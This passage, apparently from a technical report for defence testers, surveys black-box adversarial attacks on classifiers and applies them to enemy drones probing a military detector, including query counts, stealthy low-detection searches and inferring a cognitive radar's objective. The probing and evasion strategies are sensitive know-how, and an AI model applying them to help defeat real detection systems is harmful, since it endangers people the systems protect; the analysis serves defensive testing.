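The earliest hard-label method, the Boundary Attack of 2017, moved randomly along the boundary and discarded every probe that failed to evade. HopSkipJump improved on it largely by also using the probes that failed. Cheng and colleagues instead measured the distance from the wanted input to the boundary in a given direction. Suppose the enemy knows that the boundary is 5.66 away from (7, 8) in the direction of (3, 4). One probe at about the same distance in a slightly different direction, such as (2.5, 4.6), tests whether the new direction is better. That drone scores 9.6 and goes unnoticed, so the enemy learns without another bisection that the boundary is closer that way. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *ADBA*, compared two candidate directions by trying both at one distance and adjusting that distance until only one succeeded, which took four queries on average.

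In December 2025, Xu and colleagues added momentum to the search. Each step keeps part of the earlier movement, and the attack estimates the slope at the point where that movement would lead. A second version also uses slopes calculated on substitute models. In the researchers' own experiments, the new methods needed fewer queries than 13 earlier attacks.

Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, studied how to find the starting input, which most earlier work had taken for granted. Finding one is hard when the attacker needs a particular wrong answer. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, they took directions from the original picture towards other pictures. Directions based on a picture from the wanted category reached that category 10% of the time, compared with only 0.5% for directions based on a picture from any other category. Their attack generates many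 varied directions of the first kind and tests each with one query. This difficulty hardly arises with a detector that either reacts or doesn't, because it can be wrong about a real drone in only one way. It would matter against a system that sorts objects into many types, if the enemy needed a drone to pass as one particular type.

### Attackers that learn from experience

All these searches start from scratch with each new input. In *Adversarial Agents*, Domico, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train attackers that carry experience from one image to the next. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns to favour those that earn a reward. At each step their program, the agent, slightly changes five of an image's 3,072 pixel values and sends the result to the classifier. In the basic version, the reward is the fall in the classifier's confidence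 in the correct answer. The attack ends when the classifier makes a mistake or the agent runs out of steps.

Researchers trained agents against three classifiers on two image collections, one of everyday objects and one of house numbers. During training, the agents' success rate rose by up to 13.2%, and the average number of queries per successful attack fell by up to 16.9%. The agents then did about as well on images they had never attacked, which is the best evidence that they had learned something general about each classifier.

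Domico and colleagues report that their agent succeeded up to 17 percentage points more often than Square Attack, a score-based random search, with 31% fewer queries. That result comes from one classifier of house numbers, where the agent succeeded on 65% of images and Square Attack on 48%. But the agent also distorted the images more, by 0.42 on average against 0.30. A version held to 0.30 succeeded on 60%, with 255 queries per success against Square Attack's 273. Across all six pairings of classifier and image collection, this limited version beat Square Attack four times and lost twice, so the advantage holds only in some cases and is smaller than the top figures suggest.

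The agents also depend on score feedback, both to observe the situation and to compute their reward. An enemy who sees only whether the weapon fires couldn't train one as designed. HopSkipJump, which uses only labels, succeeded on 38% of the same house-number images and used 639 queries per success, which gives some idea of how much the scores help. The query figures also exclude training, which took 1,200 rounds of updates. Domico and colleagues suggest that a real attacker could spread the training queries over time or train on a substitute model. They also suspect that an agent trained against one classifier would adapt quickly to another, but they haven't tested this.

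An enemy can carry experience from one attack to the next without scores or even a program. In the example, an enemy who has learned from one drone that echo counts double can start the next design by cutting its echo. An estimate that assumes each attack starts from scratch will overstate how many queries such an enemy needs for later attacks.

### What an online service allows and the field doesn't

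*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes an adversary who sends inputs to something like an online service and gets back the top label. Xu and colleagues consider similar targets, namely cloud image services and biometric recognisers. Such a service accepts any image exactly as sent. It usually gives the same answer to the same image, stays the same while the attack lasts, and charges little for each query. None of these conditions holds reliably for a fielded weapon, which hampers the three families in different ways.

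Exact control of the input matters most in hard-label search. Chen and colleagues base the required precision on the number of features. For a small colour image with 3,072 values, bisection narrows the position to about one part in 170,000 of the distance it searches, and the test changes around the boundary are about one three-thousandth of the distance to the wanted image. With ten features, the same rules give about 3% and 10%, so a coarse version of the search is more plausible for a physical object described by a few numbers. Even so, an engineer can't build a drone to an exact echo of 2.875 and speed of 3.875, because its echo changes with the angle from which the radar sees it, and a bigger engine may raise both values together. A blend of two images is always another image, but an object halfway between a gull and an attack drone may be impossible to build. Training a substitute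 model requires less control, because the enemy needs to know what each probe looked like but doesn't have to place it at a chosen point.

Field conditions also change between probes. This makes score-based search by small changes fragile, even if the enemy can read the score. If the weather shifts the detector's score by half a point between flights, it hides the 0.2 that a small change in echo would add. Hard-label search is instead vulnerable to wrong answers, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues showed on handwritten digits. When they made 5% of the answers wrong at random, HopSkipJump's typical change to an image became almost four times as large, and at 10% six times as large. Sending each query three times and taking the majority answer nearly eliminated the increase at 5%, but at 10% the changes were still about twice as large as with no wrong answers.

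Bisection is the step most vulnerable to random detector errors. Suppose the detector fails to react to the drone at (4, 5), which scores 13 and should have set it off. The enemy then searches only between (4, 5) and (7, 8), where the detector normally catches everything. The search ends at (4, 5), with a drone that will probably be caught the next time. Small changes around that point all draw reactions, so the enemy can't use them to tell which way the boundary runs. The averaging step is much less sensitive to errors. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' formula shows that a 5% rate of random errors shortens the average arrow without turning it, and about 23% more probes make up for the loss.

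PopSkipJump replaces ordinary bisection with a statistical search. It treats the chance of a reaction as a curve that rises gradually across the boundary, probes where the answer should be most informative, and estimates the error rate as it goes. At both noise levels, it matched the results HopSkipJump achieved when responses contained no errors. However, it assumes that repeated probes fail independently, which isn't true when a crew has run out of missiles.

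If a lasting change to the detector moves only its threshold, the enemy's estimate of the boundary's direction still holds and a new bisection is enough. If the weights change as well, that estimate is also out of date. A substitute model's failure can be harder to notice, because a model trained on answers from before and after the change may match neither version of the detector. Suya and colleagues do not cover changing targets in their survey.

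Probing a fielded system has consequences for the attacker, and the defender can observe the probes. By contrast, Chen and colleagues noted that Google's image service accepted 1,800 requests a minute, and a rejected image has almost no consequences for its sender. Around a boundary point, about half of the changes fall on the detected side, so a hard-label search against a weapon inherently produces detected queries. A score-based search that begins with the wanted input produces even more, because the system detects nearly every probe until the attack succeeds. The defender may also recognise a run of similar probes.

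A substitute model needs fewer such probes because the enemy can train it on records of ordinary flights, as long as the records show what each aircraft looked like to the sensor and how the system responded. The enemy must still fly the attack to find out whether it transfers to the real system.

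## How many interactions does the learning need?

An enemy searching for a single threshold may need only five probes. Published attacks on image classifiers have used from a few dozen to about a million queries. The number depends mainly on how many features the enemy must search, how often the responses are misleading, how much the enemy loses when a probe is detected, and how much the enemy already knows.

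### A single threshold

Suppose an enemy is testing one feature, the strength of a drone's radar echo, and the weakest echo that draws a reaction could be any of 30 levels. The enemy bisects the range, starting with a drone whose echo is at level 15. A reaction means the threshold is 15 or lower, and silence means it is higher. Each answer rules out about half of the remaining levels. Five probes are enough, because five yes-or-no answers can distinguish $2^5=32$ cases.

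Errors make the search much longer. If each answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, all five will be right only about a third of the time, and a single error spoils the result. The enemy can fly each probe nine times and go with the majority. The majority is wrong about 2% of the time, and the whole search fails just under 10% of the time, but the search now takes 45 probes. An enemy who stops repeating a probe once five answers agree gets the same results with about 31 probes on average.

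There is a limit to how far a cleverer method can reduce this. The lower bound in *Noisy Search with Comparative Feedback* (2012), which goes back to work by Rényi in 1961, is roughly

$$\frac{\log_2 n}{1-H(p)},\qquad H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

where $n$ is the number of levels and $p$ is the chance of a wrong answer. An error-free answer supplies at most one bit of information. With 20% errors, $H(p)$ is 0.72, so each answer supplies at most 0.28 bits. Picking one level out of 30 takes 4.9 bits, or about 18 probes. An enemy willing to fail one time in ten could manage with a few fewer.

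An efficient search assigns a probability to every possible threshold, probes near the middle of that distribution and updates it after each answer. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, proved that a search of this kind needs close to the minimum number of samples when the number of levels is very large. In their experiments it beat simple repetition on scales of 1,000 levels or more, and with a billion levels simple repetition needed 2.3 times as many samples. With 30 levels the gain would probably be smaller.

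A fixed error rate is also too simple, because a real detector's answers become less predictable near its threshold. Gretta and Price compare this to finding the dose that kills half of a population, where the results are least clear near the right dose. In their model, the chance of a reaction rises gradually from level to level, and the searcher only has to find a level close to the target. Suppose the enemy wants the echo at which the system reacts half of the time, give or take ten percentage points. In the worst case, the system reacts 40% of the time at every level below the threshold and 60% at every level above it, and the minimum for 30 levels rises to about 170 probes. Halving the margin to five points roughly quadruples that number.

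Confirming a gap can take more flights than finding it, because an attacker usually wants a drone that gets through more than half of the time. To be 95% confident that the system reacts to fewer than one in ten flights of a promising design, the attacker would need 29 flights in a row without a reaction.

The crew adds a different kind of error. In the earlier example, the crew fired on only 45 of every 100 flights by a drone that its detector usually caught. The enemy would learn from a single shot that the system could see the drone. But it would take five flights in a row without a shot before the chance of such a run from this crew fell to 5%, and that calculation assumes that each flight is independent.

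### When a reaction costs a drone

Bisection uses the fewest probes, but about half of them draw a reaction. An enemy who loses a drone to each reaction would rather search more slowly and lose fewer. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) pointed out in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that this is the well-known puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, with only a few eggs to break. With one egg, the only safe method is to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time.

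With $Q$ probes and at most $m$ losses, an enemy can distinguish at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{m}\binom{Q}{i}$$

possible thresholds. Each threshold has to produce its own pattern of reactions and silences, and $\binom{Q}{i}$ is the number of patterns with exactly $i$ reactions. For 30 levels, the formula gives these minimums:

| Losses the enemy can afford | Probes needed at worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29 |
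| 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 |
| 4 or more | 5 |

Allowing a second loss makes by far the largest difference. An enemy who can accept two losses starts at level 8 and, as long as the system doesn't react, moves up to 15, 21 and 26. After the first loss, the enemy returns to just above the last unnoticed level and climbs one level at a time. If the system reacts at 15, for example, the threshold must be between 9 and 15, and the enemy needs at most six more probes to find it.

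These figures assume error-free responses, and errors are especially disruptive when the search permits few losses. If the system wrongly reacts to one in five objects below its threshold, an enemy who starts at the lowest level and works up has only an 11% chance of getting past ten levels below the threshold without losing a drone.

Most enemies have no fixed limit on how many drones they can lose, but a lost drone costs them more than one that returns. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) gives a search method that works for any ratio between the two costs. If a detected probe costs $c$ times as much as an undetected one, the search tests a point $1/(c+1)$ of the way up from the undetected end of the remaining range. When the costs are equal, this is ordinary bisection, and when $c$ is very large, the search climbs one level at a time. With a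 ratio of ten to one, the first probe in the example is at level 3.

The averages for the four plans, if all 30 levels are equally likely and a lost drone costs ten times as much as a safe flight, are as follows:

| Plan | Probes | Losses | Total cost, in safe flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisection | 4.9 | 2.6 | 28.0 |
| One level at a time | 15.5 | 1.0 | 24.2 |
| Two-loss plan | 6.0 | 1.7 | 21.3 |
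| Cost-weighted split | 8.5 | 1.3 | 20.5 |

Bisection uses the fewest probes but costs the most. The cost-weighted split saves about a quarter here, and the saving grows with the ratio. At 1,000 to one, Salmani and colleagues found that bisection cost about 2.5 times as much as their search. For a tester, this means that the number of probes an enemy needs depends on the enemy's drones and time as well as on the detector. An enemy with cheap drones and little time will use a few probes and lose half of them, while one with few drones and plenty of time may fly many probes that the defender never notices.

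### Several features at once

The problem of evading detectors with many features comes from spam filtering. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek asked how an adversary could learn just enough about a classifier to get past it. They gave efficient algorithms for doing this with linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold.

When a detector's boundary is linear, the enemy needs few probes to find the smallest total change across all features that evades it, because that change involves only one feature. The enemy can get the drone at (7, 8) past the imaginary detector that counts echo double by cutting only its echo, to just under 1. This is a change of about 6 points, and cutting some speed in place of echo would make the total larger. If the enemy searches along one feature at a time, the number of probes grows only in proportion to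 the number of features.

Nelson and colleagues give the number of steps for each such search. If the enemy knows that the minimal cost of evasion lies somewhere in a range whose top is $G$ times its bottom, finding it to within a factor of $1+\epsilon$ takes

$$L=\left\lceil \log_2\frac{\log_2 G}{\log_2(1+\epsilon)}\right\rceil$$

steps. For a tenfold range this is four steps to get within 25% of the minimum and eight to get within 1%. Great precision is therefore inexpensive when answers are reliable.

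Their results extend to curved boundaries if one side is convex. Suppose the detected side is convex. The inputs that the enemy can reach within a given total cost form a diamond around the wanted input, with two corners for each feature, one for increasing it and one for decreasing it. If the detector reacts at every corner, convexity guarantees that it reacts everywhere inside the diamond. With ten features, the enemy can thus rule out the whole diamond with 20 queries and complete the four-step search with at most 80. With 100 features, the limit is 800. These limits are for a simple version of the search. Nelson and colleagues offer faster versions, including one that solves the linear case with fewer queries than Lowd and Meek's method, which reconstructs the boundary first.

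The number of probes needed to copy a general convex boundary grows exponentially with the number of features. For comparison, ten features with ten possible values each have ten billion combinations, and an evader can leave almost all of them untested.

These theoretical counts treat every query alike, so they understate what an attacker would lose when searching against a weapon. Whenever the attacker tests a diamond that is too small, the detector reacts at every corner, so with ten features a single step loses 20 drones. Nelson and colleagues also note that starting from the wanted input makes the attacker's intentions easier to infer, but they set this aside because they aimed to analyse the best possible attack.

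Hard-label attacks that estimate the direction of the boundary, such as HopSkipJump, also need more probes as the number of features grows. The formula from Simon-Gabriel and colleagues gives 14 random probes for a good estimate (an expected cosine of 0.95) with two features, about 130 with ten, and about 1,400 with 100. The attack must make a new estimate in every round.

### Counts from image classifiers

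A colour photograph in the standard ImageNet test format consists of 150,528 numbers. The original Boundary Attack needed more than 100,000 queries to reliably find small changes that fool the classifier. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) say that attacks usually take between a thousand and a million queries, and that even the most efficient ones they tested took thousands or tens of thousands.

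A query count means little without the size of the permitted change and the success rate. Debenedetti and colleagues ran several attacks on ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, and reported how many queries each took to bring the median change down to a set size. Shukla, Sahu and colleagues (2021), in *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, instead gave each attack at most 1,000 queries per image and counted successes. Their own method, Bayes attack, uses the classifier's earlier answers to predict which change is most worth trying next. In the table, "total change" is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, measured over all their pixel values. A total change of 10 is equivalent to altering each value by about 2.6% of the brightness range.

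| Attack | Permitted change | Images evaded | Queries | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Total change of 10 | 50% | 9,731 | Debenedetti and colleagues |
| Boundary Attack | Total change of 10 | 50% | 4,555 | Debenedetti and colleagues |
| Sign-OPT | Total change of 10 | 50% | 2,873 | Debenedetti and colleagues |
| HopSkipJump | Total change of 10 | 50% | 1,752 | Debenedetti and colleagues |
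| RayS | About 3% per value | 50% | 328 | Debenedetti and colleagues |
| HopSkipJump, limited to 1,000 | Total change of 10 | 15% | 887 | Shukla and colleagues |
| Bayes attack, limited to 1,000 | Total change of 10 | 37% | 64 | Shukla and colleagues |
| Bayes attack, limited to 1,000 | 5% per value | 67% | 46 | Shukla and colleagues |

The last three query counts are averages over successful attacks only, so they understate how many queries an attacker should expect to need. In the final row, the attack failed on about a third of the images after using all 1,000 queries. Including those failures, it used about 530 queries per success. An attacker could give up sooner, but wouldn't know beforehand which images were easy.

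Still, a few dozen queries is very few for fooling the classifier on most images when the inputs are this large, and it was possible partly because the attack searched a much smaller space. Shukla and colleagues described each change with a few hundred numbers, 972 in one example, and expanded it to cover the full image. Knowing which kinds of change are likely to matter also helped. For the total-change attacks, they used smooth patterns that vary slowly across the picture. With a permitted change of 20, these patterns succeeded on 67% of images, compared with 33% for random patterns in a space of similar size, and needed about the same number of queries on average.

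The size of the permitted change matters about as much. Bayes attack succeeded on 20% of images with the limit at 5, 37% at 10 and 67% at 20. Image researchers set these limits so that a person still sees the same picture. A drone designer can make the drone look nothing like the original, but it still has to carry its payload to the target.

Few published tests use a number of features close to what an aircraft designer might work with. One exception is *DeltaBound Attack* (Rossi, 2022), which attacked several kinds of classifier trained on a medical dataset with 30 features, as well as image classifiers. Rossi allowed 500 queries per attack on the medical data and 1,000 on images. On the medical data, his method consistently found smaller changes to the input than HopSkipJump did. Rossi chose the 500-query limit, so it doesn't show how many queries an attacker needs. According to him, measuring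 the distance to the boundary in one direction takes four to eight queries, compared with one for a simple comparison.

### Fewer reactions, more probes

The attacks in the first five rows of that table drew a great many reactions. Debenedetti and colleagues counted a query as flagged if the classifier still recognised the image as belonging to the category that the attacker wanted to escape. Between half and 84% of the queries were flagged. HopSkipJump's 1,752 queries included 953 flagged ones, and RayS's 328 included 244. The researchers argue that attackers of a security system should minimise

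$$Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0+Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}},$$

where $c_0$ is the basic cost of any query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the extra cost of a flagged one.

Stealthy attacks reduce the number of flagged queries when measuring the distance to a boundary. The attacker approaches from the undetected side in small steps and stops at the first flagged query. If the range contains 1,000 steps, this can take up to 1,000 queries, but only one is flagged. Taking large steps until a query is flagged, then small steps from the last unflagged point, reduces the maximum to about 63 queries, with two flagged. This approach doesn't work for testing random directions around a boundary point, because the attacker would already need to know the boundary's shape to avoid being flagged.

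Stealthy versions of the attacks made 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flagged queries than the originals, but the effect on total queries varied greatly. The stealthy version of RayS needed between 103 and 181 flagged queries on three image tasks, 2.1 to 2.4 times fewer than the original, but made 2.1 to 3.4 times as many queries overall. A variant that used large and small steps, and stopped measuring once it had found a clear improvement, made 1.77 times fewer flagged queries than the original and 8% fewer unflagged ones.

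For attacks that minimise total change, reducing flagged queries took far more extra queries, raising the total by a factor of 350 to 1,420. The 7.3-fold saving comes from OPT, an early and inefficient attack, whose flagged queries fell from 4,975 to 686. That is only 1.4 times fewer than ordinary HopSkipJump needed. The stealthiest attack, a hybrid of the two, needed 1.5 to 1.8 times fewer flagged queries than HopSkipJump. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that the trade might be worthwhile if a flagged query is about 1,000 times as damaging to the attacker as an unflagged one. Their ImageNet counts put the break-even point for the hybrid attack nearer 3,300, since it saved about 340 flagged queries but added more than a million unflagged ones.

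They also tested the two versions of RayS on a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 pictures. The original needed 225 queries, of which the detector flagged 172. The stealthy version needed 311, of which it flagged 79. The stealthy version is therefore better for the attacker if avoiding a flag matters at least about as much as saving a query. If a platform restricts an account after seven violations, as the researchers assumed from Meta's published policy, the attacker would need 12 accounts with the stealthy version and 25 with the original. This is one of the more realistic tests of a hard-label attack, because the detector was a real product and accepted only ordinary image files. However, the attack was allowed to change the pictures four times as much as in the laboratory comparison, and a person could see the change.

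Salmani and colleagues objected that the stealthy attacks treat unflagged queries as if they used no resources. They calculated that an attacker on the social network X might lose ten accounts over 100 flagged posts, but that the million unflagged posts they associate with those 100 would exceed the combined daily limits of about 400 accounts. The million may be too high, since the ImageNet counts from Debenedetti and colleagues imply about 1.1 million unflagged queries for some 600 flagged ones. The objection holds at either ratio, and it applies even more strongly to an adversary who has to make a flight for each query.

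Salmani and colleagues also found a way to draw fewer reactions when testing random directions. They move the centre of the tests from the boundary to a point slightly on the undetected side, so most tests go unnoticed, and give more weight to the few that draw a reaction. The benefit depends on how much more a flagged query counts than an unflagged one. On one classifier, with flagged queries counting twice as much, combining this method with the cost-weighted search reduced HopSkipJump's median total change from 2.24 to 2.13 for the same weighted query total. At 100 to one, it fell from 4.66 to 2.16. The new attacks also beat the stealthy version of HopSkipJump at ratios of 10,000 to one and above. The method assumes the boundary is nearly flat around the point under test, which may not be true of every classifier.

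For social networks, Debenedetti and colleagues estimated a ratio of 1,000 or 10,000 to one. The ratio is probably much lower for a small drone, because even a safe flight needs a crew and a launch site and risks revealing both. If so, the million-query attacks are irrelevant to drones, and testers should focus on the moderate trade-offs.

### Estimating a number for the field

There appears to be no public count of the probes an enemy needed, or would need, to find a gap in a fielded military classifier. The nearest historical records are Poteat's account of the Cuban operation, which is incomplete, and Nance's mission counts, which are for measuring radar signals. Li and colleagues say that query attacks also work in the physical world, but give no query counts for those attacks. Because a drone's echo changes with the viewing angle, an enemy who checks every design from five angles needs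 five times as many flights as one who checks from a single angle.

Some differences between the laboratory and the field reduce the number of interactions needed. One is that an enemy can change only a few features. A drone's designer may be able to vary its size, speed, altitude and a handful of other things, often in coarse steps. With four features at eight levels each, an enemy that searches one feature at a time needs 12 error-free probes, compared with the hundreds or thousands of queries used on photographs.

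Prior knowledge narrows the range the enemy must search. Suppose the enemy knows from intelligence or physics that the threshold lies among eight levels rather than 30. With bisection and error-free probes, this reduces the number of probes only from five to three. An enemy who can lose only one drone saves far more, because the worst case falls from 29 probes to seven. Good intelligence is therefore most valuable to an enemy with few drones to lose. If the intelligence is wrong and the threshold lies outside those eight levels, the search will still produce an answer, but it will be wrong.

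A substitute model can reduce the number of probes to almost none if attacks on it transfer to the real system. According to Debenedetti and colleagues, pure transfer attacks are perfectly stealthy because they send no queries to the target, but they succeed less often than attacks tailored to it. Training the substitute on the target's own answers would require some probes again, including some that the target flags. Substitutes can also considerably improve attacks that do query the target. Suya and colleagues found that adding them to an existing attack overturned a published claim that a newer attack was better.

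Captured equipment can remove the limit on queries, as Suya and colleagues point out for models that run on an attacker's own hardware. At one image per second, the 1,752 queries in the HopSkipJump test would take half an hour. The attacker would have no reason to be stealthy, because flagged queries would have no consequences. Field probes would then be needed only to check that systems still in service behave like the captured one, which may run older software and lacks its crew.

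Several units can also pool their results. Li and colleagues warn that attackers on the internet can share partial results between accounts, so blocking one account doesn't stop the search. If ten units each fly three probes at a different site, and the sites have identical detectors, the units get 30 results in total, though no site faces more than three probes. If the detectors have different settings, the pooled results may not fit any of them.

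Pooling also saves time when each answer takes a night to collect and interpret. Bisection of 30 levels takes five nights because each probe depends on the last answer. An enemy who flies five probes on the first night can divide the levels into six groups of five, and four more on the second night will identify the right level, for a total of nine probes in two nights. Finishing in one night would take 29 probes, one for every level except the last.

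Delay matters mainly because the detector can change in the meantime. Suppose changes in weather or maintenance move the threshold by one level a week, and the enemy gets one usable answer a week. By the end of a five-week bisection, the threshold may be four or five levels from where it started, and the early answers may no longer fit the later ones. Repeating probes to reduce errors makes this worse, because it spreads each comparison over a longer period.

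After a deliberate update that moves only the threshold, the new search can be short. If the enemy knows the threshold moved at most three levels in either direction, seven possibilities remain, and three error-free probes will locate it. If 20% of probe results are wrong, the minimum is about ten.

A rough calculation for an imaginary system combines these effects. An enemy searches four features with eight levels each, which takes 12 steps. Each answer is wrong 20% of the time, so the enemy repeats every probe until five answers agree, which takes about six flights per step. The search then needs around 74 flights, or just over seven weeks at ten flights a week. If a captured unit has already shown which feature matters, the search takes about 19 flights, or less than two weeks. Confirming the gap would take 29 more flights in either case, adding almost three weeks. An update every six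 weeks would probably stop the first enemy from finishing the search, but the second could finish the search and the confirmation with about a week to spare.

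## Can an observer work out what an adaptive radar is trying to achieve?

HopSkipJump and similar searches assume that the decision boundary stays still while the enemy probes, but a *cognitive radar* may move it. Such a radar uses information it has gathered about a target to adjust its waveform (the shape of its pulses), the direction of its beam, the time it spends on the target or how soon it scans the target again. It may spend more time on a drone that starts to swerve, making the drone easier to track. An enemy who recorded only whether each probe drew a reaction would have trouble locating a boundary that shifts with these adjustments.

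These adjustments also give the enemy more to observe than a yes or no. Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues asked in *Identifying Cognitive Radars* (2020) whether a drone's operator could vary its movements, record the radar's responses and infer what objective would explain them. Knowing the objective would help the operator predict how the radar would respond to a new flight. Researchers call this kind of inference *inverse reinforcement learning*. Krishnamurthy and colleagues took their method from *revealed preference*, a branch of economics dating from 1938 that tests whether a shopper's purchases fit any consistent set of tastes.

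### The radar as a shopper

Suppose an observer flies several drones, each carrying a receiver that measures how much beam time the drone gets. The observer keeps each flight pattern for a period called an epoch, which covers many radar measurements. The probe $\alpha$ lists one number per drone, which measures how precisely the radar's tracker can predict that drone's movement. The number is higher for drones that fly more steadily. The response $\beta$ lists the beam time that each drone receives.

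The test treats the probe as a list of prices and the response as a list of purchases. The model limits the precision that the radar can achieve across all the drones, so time spent on a drone that it already tracks well uses up more of the limit. The radar's total spending, price times beam time added over the drones, can't exceed a fixed budget, which the observer can set to 1. A radar is an optimiser in this sense if, in every epoch $n$,

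$$\beta_n\in\arg\max_{\alpha_n\cdot\beta\,\le\,1}U(\beta),$$

where $U$ is an objective that the observer doesn't know. The theory assumes only that more beam time on any drone raises $U$, so the radar always spends its whole budget.

The same mathematics applies to a radar that tracks one drone and adapts its waveform. The prices describe how sharply the drone manoeuvres in each component of its motion, and the purchases are how precisely the radar measures each component.

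Two imaginary radars, A and B, each watch two drones. In the first epoch, the first drone flies steadily and the second erratically, which gives prices of (1, 0.5). In the second epoch, the drones swap roles and the prices become (0.5, 1).

| Response | Cost at prices (1, 0.5) | Cost at prices (0.5, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Radar A, first epoch: (0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Radar A, second epoch: (0.8, 0.6) | 1.1 | 1.0 |
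| Radar B, first epoch: (0.8, 0.4) | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Radar B, second epoch: (0.4, 0.8) | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Radar A's choices don't conflict, because in each epoch the response it chose in the other epoch was over budget. For Radar B, both responses were within budget in both epochs. In the first epoch it chose (0.8, 0.4), even though (0.4, 0.8) would have left a fifth of the budget for improving the response further, so (0.8, 0.4) must rank higher. Its choice in the second epoch implies the opposite ranking, so no fixed objective can explain both choices.

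### Afriat's inequalities

With more epochs, a conflict can run through a longer chain, in which one response ranks above another, that one above a third, and the third above the first. The economist Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 how to check for every such cycle at once. The observer looks for a number $u_t$ and a positive number $\lambda_t$ for each epoch such that, for every pair of epochs $s$ and $t$,

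$$u_s-u_t\le\lambda_t\,\alpha_t\cdot(\beta_s-\beta_t).$$

Here $u_t$ is the value of the response in epoch $t$, and $\lambda_t$ is the value of a little extra budget in that epoch. Under the inequality, another response can have a higher value than the chosen one only if it would have used more of the budget, and the difference in value is limited. Afriat proved that the inequalities have a solution exactly when some objective fits the data. With 50 epochs there are 2,500 inequalities in 100 unknowns, which standard software can solve.

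For radar A, the inequalities reduce to $u_2-u_1\le0.1\lambda_1$ and $u_1-u_2\le0.1\lambda_2$. Setting both $u$ values to 0 and both $\lambda$ values to 1 satisfies them. For radar B, the right-hand sides are $-0.2\lambda_1$ and $-0.2\lambda_2$. Adding the two inequalities gives $0\le-0.2(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)$, which is impossible when both $\lambda$ values are positive.

Any solution gives the observer an objective that fits the data:

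$$U(\beta)=\min_t\{u_t+\lambda_t\,\alpha_t\cdot(\beta-\beta_t)\}.$$

Radar A's inequalities have many other solutions, such as one with $u_2$ raised to 0.05, and each gives a different objective. Some of these differences don't matter. Doubling every value in the objective, for example, wouldn't change the radar's choices, so no observation could reveal it. But two objectives may also match every recorded choice and differ in how they rank a response the observer has never seen. Analysts who want a single objective can pick one from the middle of the set, as Krishnamurthy (2025) notes in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, a book-length synthesis, but that choice is a convention and adds no evidence.

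The observer can still use the whole set to make a prediction. Krishnamurthy's method keeps every possible next response that is consistent with the earlier ones. Suppose that both drones next fly in the same way, each at a price of two-thirds, so that radar A can allocate 1.5 units of beam time in total. Either of its earlier responses would now fit within the budget with room to spare, so its new choice must rank above both. The new choice must therefore have exceeded the budget in both earlier epochs. This leaves between 0.5 and 1 unit for each drone, a third of the range possible without the earlier data.

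The method works only if the observer can measure at least two parts of the radar's response. If the observer can measure only one number, every objective that increases with that number fits the data equally well, because each would lead the radar to raise it as far as its limits allow. A record of shots fired or not fired therefore can't show what the radar is trying to achieve.

### Noise and the choice of probes

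Passing the test with two probes is weak evidence of an objective. At the prices in the example, a radar that picks at random among the responses that use up its budget passes eight times out of nine. A conflict appears only if its first response would be within budget in the second epoch and its second would be within budget in the first, and each has a one-in-three chance. More similar prices, such as (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), would make the random radar fail about twice as often, but the conflicts would be smaller and easier for measurement errors to hide.

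Errors can also make a real optimiser look inconsistent. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore add an allowance $\Phi$ to the inequalities and find the smallest value that makes them solvable:

$$u_s-u_t\le\lambda_t\left[\alpha_t\cdot(\bar\beta_s-\bar\beta_t)+\Phi\right].$$

The bar marks a measured response, which includes an error $\epsilon$. They simulate the errors many times and, each time, find the largest value of $\alpha_t\cdot(\epsilon_t-\epsilon_s)$ over all pairs of epochs, which is the most allowance that errors alone could require. If this value exceeds the observed $\Phi$ in at least, say, 5% of the simulations, they accept the radar as an optimiser. They prove that this rule wrongly rejects a true optimiser at most 5% of the time.

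Radar B needs an allowance of 0.2. If each measured value has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, errors alone could make an allowance that large necessary about 21% of the time, and the observer would wrongly accept radar B as an optimiser. With errors half as large, this could happen only about 1% of the time, and the observer would reject radar B. The rule accepts a radar unless the evidence against it is strong, so poor measurements make more radars look like optimisers.

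Krishnamurthy and colleagues used 50 random probes to test whether simulated radars were optimising an objective. Without measurement errors, radars with three different objectives all passed, and a radar that responded at random usually failed. A harder simulation had three targets, 20 epochs and measurement errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. In that simulation, the researchers could not use random probes to distinguish an optimiser from a radar whose priorities changed at random.

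A search program then improved the probes over 200 rounds, and the rate at which the test wrongly accepted the random radar fell from 1 to about 0.2. Twenty epochs is far fewer than the thousands of queries used in many image attacks, but the observer would still mistake about one random radar in five for an optimiser.

The 20 epochs also don't include designing the probes. The search program measures how often the test wrongly accepts a radar that isn't an optimiser, so it has to be run on a radar already known not to be one. Even if each measurement used only one set of 20 responses, two measurements a round for 200 rounds would take 8,000 epochs. An observer would have to do this on a simulated radar, much as other attackers rehearse on a substitute model, and then fly only the finished probes. The result would depend on how closely the simulation resembled the real alternatives. A radar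 that follows fixed rules is more orderly than one with random priorities, and may be harder to tell from an optimiser.

### Responding slightly worse on purpose

A radar's designer can make its objective harder to infer by having the radar depart slightly from its best response. *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022) gives a method for doing this. It defines the margin as how far the radar's true objective is from failing Afriat's test. A setting $\eta$ fixes how much of the margin to remove, from none at 0 to all of it at 1, and a program finds the responses that meet this target with the least loss of performance. The radar's signals remain as easy to detect, but its true objective becomes a poor explanation of them.

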